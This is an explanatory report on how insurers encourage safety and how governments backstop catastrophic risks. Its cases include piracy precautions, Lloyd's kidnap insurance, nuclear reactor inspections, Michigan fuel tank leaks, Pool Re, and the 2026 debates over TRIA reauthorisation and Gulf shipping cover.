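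Insurers can also prevent losses by giving advice. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe pollution insurers who send engineers to landfills to explain how to handle waste more safely. But a consultant could sell the same service without insurance, so Trout separates the benefit of buying an insurer's expertise from the more controversial claim that insurance itself leads firms to take more care.

### Ships in pirate waters

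From about 2008 to 2012, Somali pirates seized merchant ships across the western Indian Ocean and held them for ransom. Shipping organisations responded with a guide, *Best Management Practices*. It advised owners to register voyages with a naval coordination centre, post extra lookouts, string razor wire along the rails and prepare a citadel, a fortified room where the crew could wait for rescue. It also recommended full speed, because there were no reports of pirates boarding a ship moving faster than 18 knots. Many owners went further and hired private armed guards.

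The guide was only advice, but underwriters encouraged owners to follow it by asking about precautions before they quoted and by charging less for ships with guards. Suppose the additional premium for a $60 million tanker is 0.1 percent, or $60,000. A 30 percent discount for carrying guards would save the owner $18,000. If the guards cost $40,000, the discount would cover less than half of that, so the owner would also need other reasons to hire them, such as the safety of the crew.

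The International Maritime Bureau, an industry body that records piracy, counted the following attacks by Somali pirates.

| Year | Attacks | Hijackings | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 219 | 49 | 22% |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 | 12% |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 | 19% |
| 2013 | 15 | 2 | 13% |

At the 2010 success rate, the 237 attacks in 2011 would have produced 53 hijackings instead of 28, which suggests that ships had become harder to capture. After 2011, hijackings fell because pirates attacked less often, not because a smaller share of attacks succeeded. Better-protected ships may have discouraged them, but so may the warships patrolling the area. American officials said in 2012 that pirates had never hijacked a ship with armed guards. That is strong evidence that guards helped, although owners who paid for guards probably also took other precautions. None of these figures shows how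 many owners hired guards because of the discount.

### Kidnap insurance at Lloyd's

The insurer's influence is easier to trace after a kidnapping, because the insurer provides the ransom advisers. Anja Shortland, an economist at King's College London, became interested in the subject when she wondered how Somali pirates could hold a ship in plain view of the coast for months, negotiate with its owner and then usually let it go.

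Companies buy kidnap insurance for staff who work in dangerous places. According to Shortland's *Held to ransom* (2019), the insurer first tries to prevent kidnappings by putting the client in touch with security consultants who know which chiefs, militias or other groups control an area. Much of their advice sounds ordinary, such as which hotel or taxi company to use, but some of it steers money to local strongmen, who then have a reason to protect the client's staff. If a strongman breaks the arrangement, the consultants can send several companies' business elsewhere.

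If a kidnapping happens anyway, the insurer pays for a specialist adviser, who first confirms that the caller holds a living hostage. Where possible, a relatively poor party bargains, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary. This is one reason companies do not tell employees about the cover. The adviser also teaches the family never to raise an offer in response to a threat, because the kidnappers would then threaten again. The ransom should not exceed the kidnappers' costs. Shortland reports that for many years, pirates in the Niger Delta reliably returned hostages within a week for about $10,000.

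A higher ransom offer might free one hostage sooner, but it would encourage more kidnappings. Suppose a quick settlement saves an insurer $60,000 in fees and delays but adds $400,000 to future claims across the market. An insurer with a twentieth of the market would pay only $20,000 of those claims and gain $40,000 overall. A single insurer that covered everyone would pay the full $400,000, so it would hold out for a lower ransom. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (Shortland, 2017) applies the economist Ronald Coase's reasoning to this problem and predicts that either one firm will take over the market or a government will have to regulate it.

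Shortland explains in Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016) that about 20 syndicates compete to sell kidnap insurance, and that Lloyd's syndicates write or reinsure all of it. They could not enforce an ordinary contract against overpaying, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove an adviser had cut corners. Instead, they must all follow one negotiation protocol, and Lloyd's can exclude a syndicate that departs from it. The syndicates also share information about past cases, and an outsider would struggle to set a price without it. An underwriter who passes on false information, or leaks information outside the market, can lose access to the shared information, according to a passage by Shortland in Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017).

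Shortland reports that about 98 percent of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely, and that most ransoms are in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. She contrasts this with kidnappings by designated terrorist groups, where the law forbids insurers to help pay ransoms, so governments negotiate, and some have paid millions. The contrast supports her account but does not prove it, because terrorists often want prisoners released or policies changed, and they know a government can afford more than a family. A better test would compare insured and uninsured victims of the same gangs. Efforts to keep ransoms low failed in Somalia, where Shortland says a few very large ransoms set off a boom in piracy that only a costly military intervention could stop.

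Cyber insurers have not achieved similar discipline over ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a report from the London defence think tank RUSI, drew on a workshop with 25 specialists from both fields and found that cyber insurers had struggled to agree on minimum security standards and had no consensus on how to negotiate. Shortland, who co-wrote the report, recalled in King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026) that insurers had paid the small early demands without question to get clients back in business quickly, and that the demands kept growing. Kidnap insurance dates from the 1930s and its underwriters work in one market that can expel them, whereas cyber insurers were competing for customers in a fast-growing market with no such authority.

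### Inspecting nuclear reactors

American reactor operators must carry liability insurance as the first of several tiers of cover for a nuclear accident. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only insurance pool that writes this cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. ANI's engineers inspect reactors, review operating incidents and examine planned modifications. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they collect information for setting premiums and recommend ways to make an accident less likely or less harmful. Their visits supplement inspections by the NRC and by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own monitoring body.

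The inspections also address smaller losses. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that the pools originally wrote the cover with a major accident in mind, but that claims over workers' routine radiation exposure were becoming a more realistic threat. Such claims give the insurer a reason to visit regularly even if the plant never has a serious accident.

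ANI turns its findings into an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. Trout, drawing on research by Gudgel, reports that the factor correlates with the NRC's reports on the same plants and with an INPO safety index, but does not say how strongly. ANI's engineers could be using the NRC's findings, many of which are published, but they are less likely to have copied the INPO index, which is usually private. The correlation suggests that the engineers can tell better-run plants from worse ones, though it does not show that their visits make any plant safer.

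The surcharge is probably a weak incentive. The average premium for a reactor site was about $1.3 million in 2022, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A 20 percent surcharge would add about $260,000 a year, which a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns in six and a half hours. Operators have stronger reasons to follow ANI's recommendations. They need the cover to operate and have no other pool to turn to, and an accident or a forced shutdown would cost them far more than any surcharge.

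### Whether insurers can act as regulators

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do some of the work of safety regulators, and sometimes do it better. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, are the leading critics of this view, which they call the "regulation thesis".

The thesis depends on insurers having better information than governments. Agencies inspect only a small sample of what they regulate, and courts see only what the parties show them. Insurers collect detailed applications, survey sites and pool their claims data. Critics point out that moral hazard exists because insurers cannot see how careful their customers are. Ben-Shahar and Logue answer that insurers and customers know different things. A factory owner knows whether the alarms work, while the insurer knows how much difference working alarms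 make. That answer is convincing for fires and car crashes, but for a catastrophe with almost no past cases, the insurer has little claims data to pool and must rely on engineering knowledge that a regulator can also acquire.

Insurers must also want to prevent losses. Once a customer has paid the premium, every loss avoided saves the insurer money, and an insurer that can reduce claims cheaply can charge less and win business. But the policy usually lasts only a year, and competitors also benefit from safety research. If an insurer with a tenth of the market spends $1 million on research that saves the industry $5 million, it saves only $500,000. American car insurers solved this problem by jointly funding an institute that crash-tests vehicles. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer losses this year, but insurers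 as a group need risk to persist so that people keep buying insurance. Others dispute that insurers act on this interest.

Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to reward insurers that find worthwhile precautions. Critics reply that competition can also reward insurers that ask for fewer precautions or charge too little. A customer who dislikes a demanding inspection can move to a less strict insurer, unless an authority like Lloyd's holds insurers to a common standard.

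Another problem is specific to liability insurance. The insurer pays only when a victim's claim succeeds, so it can save money by making claims harder to win. Trout cites studies in which insurers coached employers on avoiding discrimination lawsuits rather than preventing discrimination, and hired lawyers whose methods kept damaging information about cyberattacks out of court. Trout considers this the worst way regulation by insurance can fail, and argues that clear, strict liability would reduce the problem by leaving insurers less to gain from legal manoeuvring.

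Much of the disagreement is about what to compare insurance with. Suppose an industry would have ten accidents a year without insurance, 15 with insurance but no safety conditions, and 12 with insurance and safety conditions. The conditions prevent three accidents, but the industry still has two more than it would without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that most of what insurers do only reduces the increase in accidents that insurance itself causes, and does not deserve to be called regulation. They also regard a deductible as an absence of insurance, not as a safety measure. Trout accepts the stricter test, counting a net regulatory effect only if accidents fall below the level without insurance, which is ten in this example.

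### Underground fuel tanks in Michigan

The clearest causal evidence comes from petrol stations. In 1988 the federal government required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, through either private insurance of at least $1 million per occurrence or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that typically charged about $100 a year per tank, regardless of its condition. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required owners to have private insurance from July 1, 1995.

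*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference as a natural experiment. It compared the change in Michigan's leak rate with the changes in the other two states, using data on about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003. Where a state fund was open, almost every owner joined it instead of buying private insurance, because fuel taxes paid most of its cost. Careful owners therefore did not choose a different kind of cover from careless ones.

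Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004, Zurich's base premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a previous leak added 10 to 20 percent. For a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks, replacing them immediately instead of a year later saved about $3,300 in premiums. Yin and colleagues estimated that bringing the work forward cost the owner about $2,700, less than the premium saving. Under a state fund, the owner would have saved nothing. Some insurers also refused cover. In 1997, one of the three insurers in the study's price comparison declined to cover a typical bare-steel system from 1975.

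| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −3.95 |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −2.42 |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's annual rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Across about 26,000 facilities, that is roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At $125,000 per clean-up, the saving was about $400 million.

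About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. Those in Michigan reduced their number of tanks by 16 percent, while the number in Illinois hardly changed. The other half came from stations that eventually closed. Both states lost similar proportions of their stations, but those that closed in Michigan had been more prone to leaks. Owners might have hidden leaks from private insurers to avoid higher premiums, but Yin and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the result, because inspectors would probably find the leaks eventually and the federal penalty for not reporting one was $11,000 a day.

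The estimated effect depends on how one compares the states. Michigan started with older tanks and a higher leak rate, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities. The actual rate was about 0.95 lower, which implies about 2,000 avoided leaks over eight years instead of 3,200. That is still a substantial effect, but the evidence comes from a single policy change. Nine more states had closed their funds by 2007, and Yin and colleagues called for studies of them to check the result.

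The study also compares two kinds of insurance, rather than insurance with no insurance. It shows that risk-based premiums prevented leaks that a flat fee did not, and Abraham and Schwarcz could accept this without giving up their argument. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) address the comparison with no insurance in a related paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* They argue that insurance can lead small tank owners to take efficient precautions where fines fail, because an uninsured owner can escape a large fine by going bankrupt.

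Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites a study by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers bought car insurance. Jin and Vasserman found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer, but these drivers were already insured, so the study compares one kind of cover with another. Boomhower's research on oil drilling, which Trout also cites, is more favourable to the regulation thesis. It found that requiring insurance can improve outcomes among firms that would otherwise be judgment-proof.

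### Conditions for a net effect

Trout tries to explain these differences by identifying when insurers are most likely to reduce harm. Insurers put more effort into a few large commercial customers than into thousands of small ones, because each inspection costs less relative to the premium. Specialist insurers know the industry better, and a mutual has a direct interest in safety because its policyholders own it and pay for one another's accidents. High limits and concentrated exposure also help, because an insurer that one accident could badly hurt cannot wait for claims data to learn which customers are careless.

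Long delays between an error and a claim make premiums and deductibles less effective at encouraging safety. Asbestos exposure in the 1950s and 1960s led to lawsuits decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change what the firms had done. A deductible is also useless if the firm no longer exists when the claim arrives.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and could benefit if lawmakers accept the paper's case for compulsory cover, although the company did not fund the research. The conditions come mainly from economic theory and a collection of case studies, and nobody has tested them together. Reactor insurance meets most of them, but the evidence there is only a correlation between ratings.

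The fuel-tank insurers had a measurable effect without meeting several of these conditions. They were ordinary commercial companies with thousands of small customers, and no single leak threatened their solvency. But they could easily check a tank's age, material and construction, which were closely related to the chance of a leak. They could also learn from thousands of past leaks how much each feature mattered. An insurer of rare catastrophes may have a stronger reason to inspect its customers, but it has much less evidence about which precautions to reward.

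## Terrorism pools and government backstops

Precautions can make an attack less likely, but one could still bankrupt an insurer. Reinsurers stopped covering most terrorism after a bombing in London in 1992 and again after the September 11 attacks. Insurers that could no longer pass the risk on began to exclude it too. Each time, a government revived the market by promising to pay part of any future loss.

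In a pool, many insurers share one class of risk. Suppose 100 insurers of equal size form one, and a bomb does £200 million of damage to buildings that one of them covers. That insurer would have owed all of it on its own, but in the pool each member owes £2 million. Pooling spreads the loss but doesn't add any money to pay for it, so if the damage came to £20 billion, each member would owe £200 million, and some might fail.

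A backstop is a government's commitment to pay losses above a stated level. Insurers have to hold capital before a disaster, whereas a government can borrow afterwards and repay the debt over decades.

A backstop contains a subsidy if the government charges less for its promise than it is worth. A bailout is a payment a government decides on after the loss, to parties that had no right to it and had not paid for it. For example, eleven days after September 11, a new law gave American airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

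### Two withdrawals of cover

On April 10, 1992, the Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, set off a van bomb outside the Baltic Exchange in the City of London. It killed three people and did hundreds of millions of pounds of damage. British insurers had covered terrorism as part of ordinary commercial property insurance. That autumn, reinsurers announced that they would exclude terrorism from contracts renewing in January 1993, and insurers warned customers that they would have to exclude it too.

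In December the government agreed to back a new reinsurer, Pool Re. On April 24, 1993, before Parliament had passed the necessary law, the IRA bombed Bishopsgate, a few streets from the first site. Pool Re paid about £260 million for that attack.

American insurers did not follow the British example, even after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Standard commercial policies covered terrorism until September 2001 (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Most of this was silent cover, for which insurers had charged nothing.

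The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars, or roughly $60 billion in 2026 dollars. Business interruption accounted for about $11 billion, property damage for $9.6 billion, and liability, including the airlines', for $7.5 billion. Much of the rest went on workers' compensation, life insurance and cancelled events. Insurers had treated these as largely separate kinds of business, but the attacks led to claims on all of them at once.

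Reinsurers bore roughly two-thirds of the insured losses from the September 11 attacks. Most excluded terrorism when their contracts came up for renewal, many on January 1, 2002. By early that year, regulators in most states had allowed insurers to exclude it from commercial policies too. Workers' compensation was an exception, because state laws require it to cover injuries at work whatever the cause. Insurers in that line kept the risk without reinsurance, so some limited how many employees they would cover in one building.

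Terrorism cover was still available in places after the attacks, but at much higher prices. Chicago's O'Hare airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. Afterwards it paid $6.9 million for $150 million. The rate on line, which is the premium divided by the limit, rose from 0.017 percent to 4.6 percent, about 276 times the old rate. At the new price, insurers would break even, before expenses and the cost of capital, if an attack used up the whole limit once every 22 years. At the old price, they would have broken even with one such attack every 6,000 years.

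Lenders usually require terrorism cover on large commercial buildings, so the shortage also affected property finance. The Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby group for property owners, says the shortage delayed billions of dollars of transactions (*House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, Roundtable Weekly, 2026). The group was campaigning for a backstop, and the American economy was in recession for part of 2001, so it is hard to say how many of those deals would have gone ahead without the shortage.

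### How Pool Re works

Pool Re is a mutual that reinsures terrorism cover on commercial property in England, Wales and Scotland. Insurers choose whether to join. Under the original scheme, a member had to offer terrorism cover to any commercial property customer who asked for it and reinsure all of that cover with the pool. Otherwise members would have kept low-risk properties, such as village shops, and reinsured only high-risk ones, such as office towers. The scheme also guarded against adverse selection by customers, who could not insure only their most exposed buildings.

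After an attack, the British Treasury must certify that it was terrorism. Member insurers then pay the first part of the loss, each up to a retention based on its share of the pool's business. A yearly cap limits what members pay if there are repeated attacks. Pool Re pays the next part from its reserves, about £7 billion built up from premiums and investment returns since 1993. It also buys more than £2 billion of cover from commercial reinsurers. It first bought such cover in 2015, when private companies were again willing to take some terrorism risk. In 2019 it added a £75 million catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if an attack is large enough.

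If all of this runs out, the Treasury lends Pool Re whatever it still needs, without limit. Suppose an attack causes £12 billion of insured damage, members retain £250 million, commercial reinsurers pay £2.5 billion and Pool Re has £7 billion in reserves. The Treasury would lend the remaining £2.25 billion. Pool Re would repay it from later premiums, so the businesses that buy terrorism cover in future would bear the cost. The taxpayer would lose money only if the pool shrank or failed before repaying the loan.

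Pool Re pays a fee for this guarantee, which a 2015 agreement set at half of its premiums plus a quarter of any yearly surplus. On £300 million of yearly premiums, the share of premiums alone would be £150 million. The Treasury has never had to lend anything, because claims since 1993 total only a little over £600 million, mostly for IRA bombs in the 1990s.

Parliament and Pool Re have changed the terms of cover as attacks changed. Pool Re originally covered fire and explosion, which suited truck bombs, and in 2002 it extended the cover to nearly all causes of physical damage. After the London Bridge attack of June 2017, police closed nearby Borough Market for more than a week. Traders lost income but could not claim, because their cover required physical damage. In 2019 Parliament passed a law allowing Pool Re to reinsure such losses.

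A larger redesign took effect in April 2025. Until then, members reinsured their policies one by one, at rates Pool Re set by location. Each member now buys a single reinsurance contract for its whole terrorism business, priced on the risk of its portfolio, and has more freedom over what it charges customers. A member that covers 50 towers in one financial district should therefore pay more than one whose buildings are spread across the country, even if the total insured value is the same. This rewards insurers for avoiding accumulation, which rates set building by building cannot do.

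French law requires commercial property policies to cover terrorism, so owners cannot decline it. After September 11, insurers set up a pool called GAREAT. Its members share losses up to a set level, commercial reinsurance covers the next layer, and the state guarantees the rest without limit through the public reinsurer CCR. For large risks, GAREAT charges a percentage of the property premium that depends on the sum insured, not on the location. At a rate of 12 percent, a factory with a €100,000 property premium pays €12,000 for terrorism cover whether it is in central Paris or a small town.

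Uniform pricing makes terrorism cover affordable for likely targets at the expense of everyone else. In a voluntary market, it would lead to adverse selection, with low-risk owners tending to opt out. Making cover compulsory prevents this, but under uniform pricing an owner still saves nothing on terrorism cover by moving away from a dangerous site.

### The American backstop

The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002. Under the act, the federal government reimburses each insurer for part of its own losses, without a pool or reserve.

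Insurers must offer terrorism cover on essentially the same terms as cover for other causes of loss, but customers may refuse it, according to APPA, an association of publicly owned electric utilities. If a policy covers accidental fires, for example, the insurer must also offer to cover fires started by terrorists. But if the policy excludes a type of damage from every cause, the insurer can exclude it for terrorism too. Snape (2026), in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*, warns that such exclusions and cyberterrorism could leave businesses exposed despite the federal programme.

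The government pays only if the Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, certifies an event as an act of terrorism. The Treasury secretary cannot certify an act that causes $5 million or less in insured property and casualty losses. Under a second threshold, the programme trigger, the government pays no insurer until certified acts have caused more than $200 million of insured losses across the industry in a calendar year.

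Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the commercial lines that the programme covers. Above that, the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20 percent. If an insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums suffers a $700 million loss in a certified attack, it bears the first $200 million and $100 million of the remaining $500 million, and the government pays the other $400 million.

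| Part of the loss | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $200 million (the deductible) | $200 million | $0 |
| Remaining $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Total | $300 million | $400 million |

Once the industry's insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more, and policyholders bear the losses above that amount.

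The trigger matters most to small insurers. An insurer with $20 million of eligible premiums has a deductible of only $4 million, but if an attack causes $150 million of insured losses, all among its own customers, the industry total stays below the $200 million trigger and the insurer receives nothing. Such an insurer needs private reinsurance for losses large enough to ruin it but too small to trigger the programme.

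Because deductibles apply to each insurer, the government pays more when a loss is concentrated in one insurer than when it is spread across many. The programme therefore gives the most help to an insurer that let its exposure accumulate in one place. An insurer with $5 billion of eligible premiums has a $1 billion deductible. If ten such insurers shared a $10 billion loss from an attack equally, their deductibles would absorb all of it. If one of them bore the loss alone, the government would pay 80 percent of the remaining $9 billion, or $7.2 billion.

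### Recoupment and the size of the subsidy

Insurers pay no premium for this federal reinsurance. After an attack, the Treasury recovers its money through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. It must recover its money up to the amount by which insurers' own share of the year's losses falls short of a threshold, which has been above $40 billion since 2020. The Treasury secretary decides whether to recover anything beyond that.

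In the example, insurers bear only $300 million, so the Treasury must recoup all of its $400 million payment. The law requires it to collect 140 percent of that amount, or $560 million. If customers pay $250 billion a year for the covered lines, that is about 0.2 percent of one year's premiums.

The Congressional Record (2026) reproduces a Congressional Budget Office estimate that extending the programme would raise both spending and revenue by several billion dollars and reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion. The deficit would fall because of the extra 40 percent. For example, if the expected payments were $3 billion and the government recouped 140 percent of them, revenue would be $4.2 billion and the deficit would fall by $1.2 billion.

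Even so, insurers receive valuable reinsurance for free. Suppose the $700 million loss has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. The government's expected payment is $400,000 a year. A private reinsurer that held the full $400 million as capital, at the 8 percent return and 20 percent expenses assumed earlier for the port, would charge $40.5 million a year. If it could diversify well enough to hold a fifth as much, it would charge $8.5 million. The subsidy is therefore large at private prices, even though its expected cost to the government is small and recoupment may return more than the government paid. Private prices are higher almost entirely because a private reinsurer has to hold capital in advance and a government doesn't.

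The government still takes on risk. A very large attack would weaken the economy just when the Treasury had to borrow, and the compulsory surcharge may not apply to most of the cost. An advance fee like Pool Re's, if based on risk, would also make insurers pay more for concentrated exposure. The American surcharge instead falls on customers in proportion to their premiums, so a bakery in Nebraska would help pay for an attack in Manhattan.

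### Take-up, price and moral hazard

More companies bought cover after the law passed. Among American clients of the broker Marsh, 27 percent had terrorism insurance on their property in 2003, 49 percent in 2004 and 58 percent in 2005. The share has since stayed around 60 percent. Cover also became cheap, typically costing a few percent of the property premium.

TRIA probably contributed to both trends, since it required insurers to offer terrorism cover and reduced their worst possible loss. But prices would probably have fallen somewhat even without a backstop, because insurers were rebuilding their capital in those years and no further attack on the scale of September 11 occurred. The programme lapsed for 12 days in January 2015, when Congress missed the deadline to renew it. Insurers did not generally withdraw cover, but nearly everyone expected a quick renewal, so the episode is weak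 evidence of what would happen if the programme ended for good.

Evidence from stock prices is less favourable. *An empirical analysis of the economic impact of federal terrorism reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) examined how investors reacted to 13 steps toward the passage of the law. Shares mostly fell in the industries that the law should have helped most, including construction, property and transport. Brown and colleagues suggest that the law may have displaced better private solutions, or that investors now expected less generous federal aid after an attack. Under the second explanation, the backstop could still be good for taxpayers, who would pay for less aid. But share prices react to many things at once, and the study does not show which explanation is right.

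Moral hazard could affect building owners, insurers or both. An owner with cheap cover has less reason to pay for guards and barriers. For most risks that would be a loss to society, but a well-guarded building may only divert terrorists to the one next door. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2005), in *Insurance, self-protection, and the economics of terrorism*, argue that owners therefore spend too much on this kind of protection, and that subsidised insurance can reduce the waste. Their argument does not apply to measures that reduce the harm from an attack without moving it elsewhere, such as shatterproof glass or better evacuation routes, so a discount for those would still be useful.

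The evidence about insurers is more worrying. *The effects of government intervention on the market for corporate terrorism insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) found that American insurers diversified their terrorism cover less than their ordinary property cover. This fits the incentives in the $10 billion example, because an insurer whose loss far exceeds its deductible passes most of the excess to the government. Customers' choices may explain part of the difference, since property owners in New York and Washington have more reason to buy terrorism cover than those elsewhere.

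### The extension to 2034

Congress meant TRIA to last three years, while the private market recovered. It has renewed the programme four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. Later versions raised the trigger from $5 million to $200 million and cut the federal share from 90 to 80 percent, so private insurers gradually took on more of the risk. The current programme expires on December 31, 2027.

On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034. The House bill would also double the minimum loss for certification to $10 million for attacks in 2029 or later. Its other changes would give the Treasury a deadline for deciding whether to certify an act, which it now lacks. The Treasury would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and normally decide within 90 days of the announcement, though it could extend the review to one year after the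 damage occurred. If it missed the final deadline, the act could not qualify.

Slow decisions are a problem because certification can determine which policy pays. The Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. Some nearby businesses had declined terrorism cover, and their policies excluded certified acts, so they could have lost their claims if the Treasury had certified the bombing. Other businesses had bought the cover and could claim either way. The House bill would shorten such uncertainty but not remove it, because the 30-day limit runs only from the start of a review, and the bill sets no deadline for starting one.

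The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28. As introduced, the bill changed only the programme's end date and recoupment deadlines (U.S. Senate, 2026, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*). The two chambers agreed on seven years but differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Either one chamber had to accept the other's text or the two had to negotiate a compromise (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

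Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026) reported on December 7 that House leaders had scheduled a vote on the Senate bill for the next day, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. If the House passes the Senate's text unchanged, the bill can go straight to the president.

Insurers, lenders and property owners supported an early renewal. Many policies run for a year or more, so one sold in early 2027 could still be in force after the programme ends. The Mortgage Bankers Association told Congress that private insurers could not supply enough terrorism cover without a federal backstop. Its members would benefit from the extension, and nobody has tested the claim since 2002. The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism under the law, so no insurer has filed a claim on the federal backstop and no policyholder has paid a surcharge.

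### The three tiers of nuclear liability

The United States already had a different kind of backstop for nuclear accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to persuade companies to build reactors at a time when insurers could offer only a small fraction of the cover a severe accident might require.

The first tier is about $500 million of liability insurance for each reactor site, provided by the pool whose engineers inspect the plants. If damages exceed that amount, the operator of every large reactor in the country must contribute to a second tier, however well it runs its own plant. Official accounts have often put the second tier at about $13 billion, but a 2023 inflation adjustment raised the maximum contribution to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion for 95 reactors.

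For a $6 billion accident, the first tier would cover $500 million, and each of the 95 reactors would owe about $58 million of the rest. The law limits each reactor's payments to about $24.7 million a year, so collecting the money would take more than two years. The limit protects operators from a sudden bill but may leave victims waiting unless someone lends against the future payments.

Operators owe victims nothing beyond the second tier. Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is needed, but has not set aside money or fixed an amount. The cap is a subsidy to the nuclear industry, because without it an operator would owe damages until its assets ran out. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion (more than $65 billion at 150 yen to the dollar), several times the two American tiers combined. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island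 in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, too little to reach the second tier.

Price-Anderson does more to encourage care than TRIA does. Both collect money after the event, but TRIA charges commercial insurance customers in general, who can do nothing to prevent an attack. Price-Anderson charges the companies that run reactors. Each could lose $158 million through a competitor's mistake, which gives them a reason to watch one another and support common safety standards. The scheme works because there are few operators, all need a licence, and each owns a valuable plant that the government can shut down if the operator refuses to pay.

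### A backstop for Gulf shipping

In March 2026 the US government tried to build a backstop during a war, whereas TRIA and Price-Anderson were in place long before anyone might need to claim on them. As war-risk premiums for the Strait of Hormuz rose, President Trump ordered the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), an agency that normally finances projects in developing countries, to offer insurance "at a very reasonable price". On March 6, six days after Iran began attacking shipping, the DFC announced a facility to insure losses of up to about $20 billion, according to Insurance Journal.

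The agency named Chubb as lead underwriter on March 11. At first the plan covered only ships and cargo. Moody's, a credit rating company, said that most shipowners moving crude oil would reject a plan without liability cover, because a mine or drone could cause an enormous spill. Chubb announced on March 20 that the plan would also cover liability, according to Carrier Management (2026).

In early April, six more American insurers (Travelers, Liberty Mutual, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG, Starr and CNA) joined Chubb and contributed another $20 billion, raising the total to $40 billion (Insurance Business, *DFC, Chubb expand maritime reinsurance to $40 billion*). Chubb would set prices, issue policies and handle claims. The DFC and other agencies would decide which ships were eligible (Maritime Professional, *DFC, Chubb Announce Additional Partners and Maritime Reinsurance Coverage*).

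Even $40 billion was small compared with one estimate of the need. JPMorgan calculated that 329 tankers in the region could require up to $352 billion of cover, including pollution liability and salvage, according to ReinAsia. That is about $1.07 billion a ship, so the larger facility could cover 37 tankers in full at any one time, and the original one about 19. The facility could cover more ships if the DFC assumed that only a few would suffer losses, because the government had committed to a total amount of losses. But the law caps the DFC's liabilities at $205 billion, and it had already used $51.5 billion of that by the end of 2025, so it could not expand the facility to meet the whole estimate.

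The limit turned out not to matter because no ship had used the facility about two months after its launch, as Sellers reported in *Washington's $40 billion Hormuz insurance fix*. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, had explained on April 22 that the government designed the insurance for ships in US military convoys, and no convoy had sailed. The Maritime Executive's *U.S.-Backed War Risk Cover for Hormuz Will Have to Wait for Convoys* adds that owners would have to buy the cover to join a convoy. Owners who already had private insurance would therefore need a second policy to get a naval escort, and no owner could buy the government cover without joining a convoy.

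Other terms were unclear. *DFC Reinsurance in the Gulf Potentially Significant But Not a Cure all*, from Anderson Kill, a law firm that represents policyholders, warned businesses not to assume that the government had solved their insurance problem. The World Economic Forum's *How war in the Middle East is turning governments into insurers* asked whether the facility would cover a European tanker carrying crude to China.

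Private insurers thought the plan addressed the wrong problem. A representative of the marine insurer NorthStandard said in Riviera's *Trump-mandated US$20Bn maritime reinsurance plan misses what is at stake* that the market was still providing cover.

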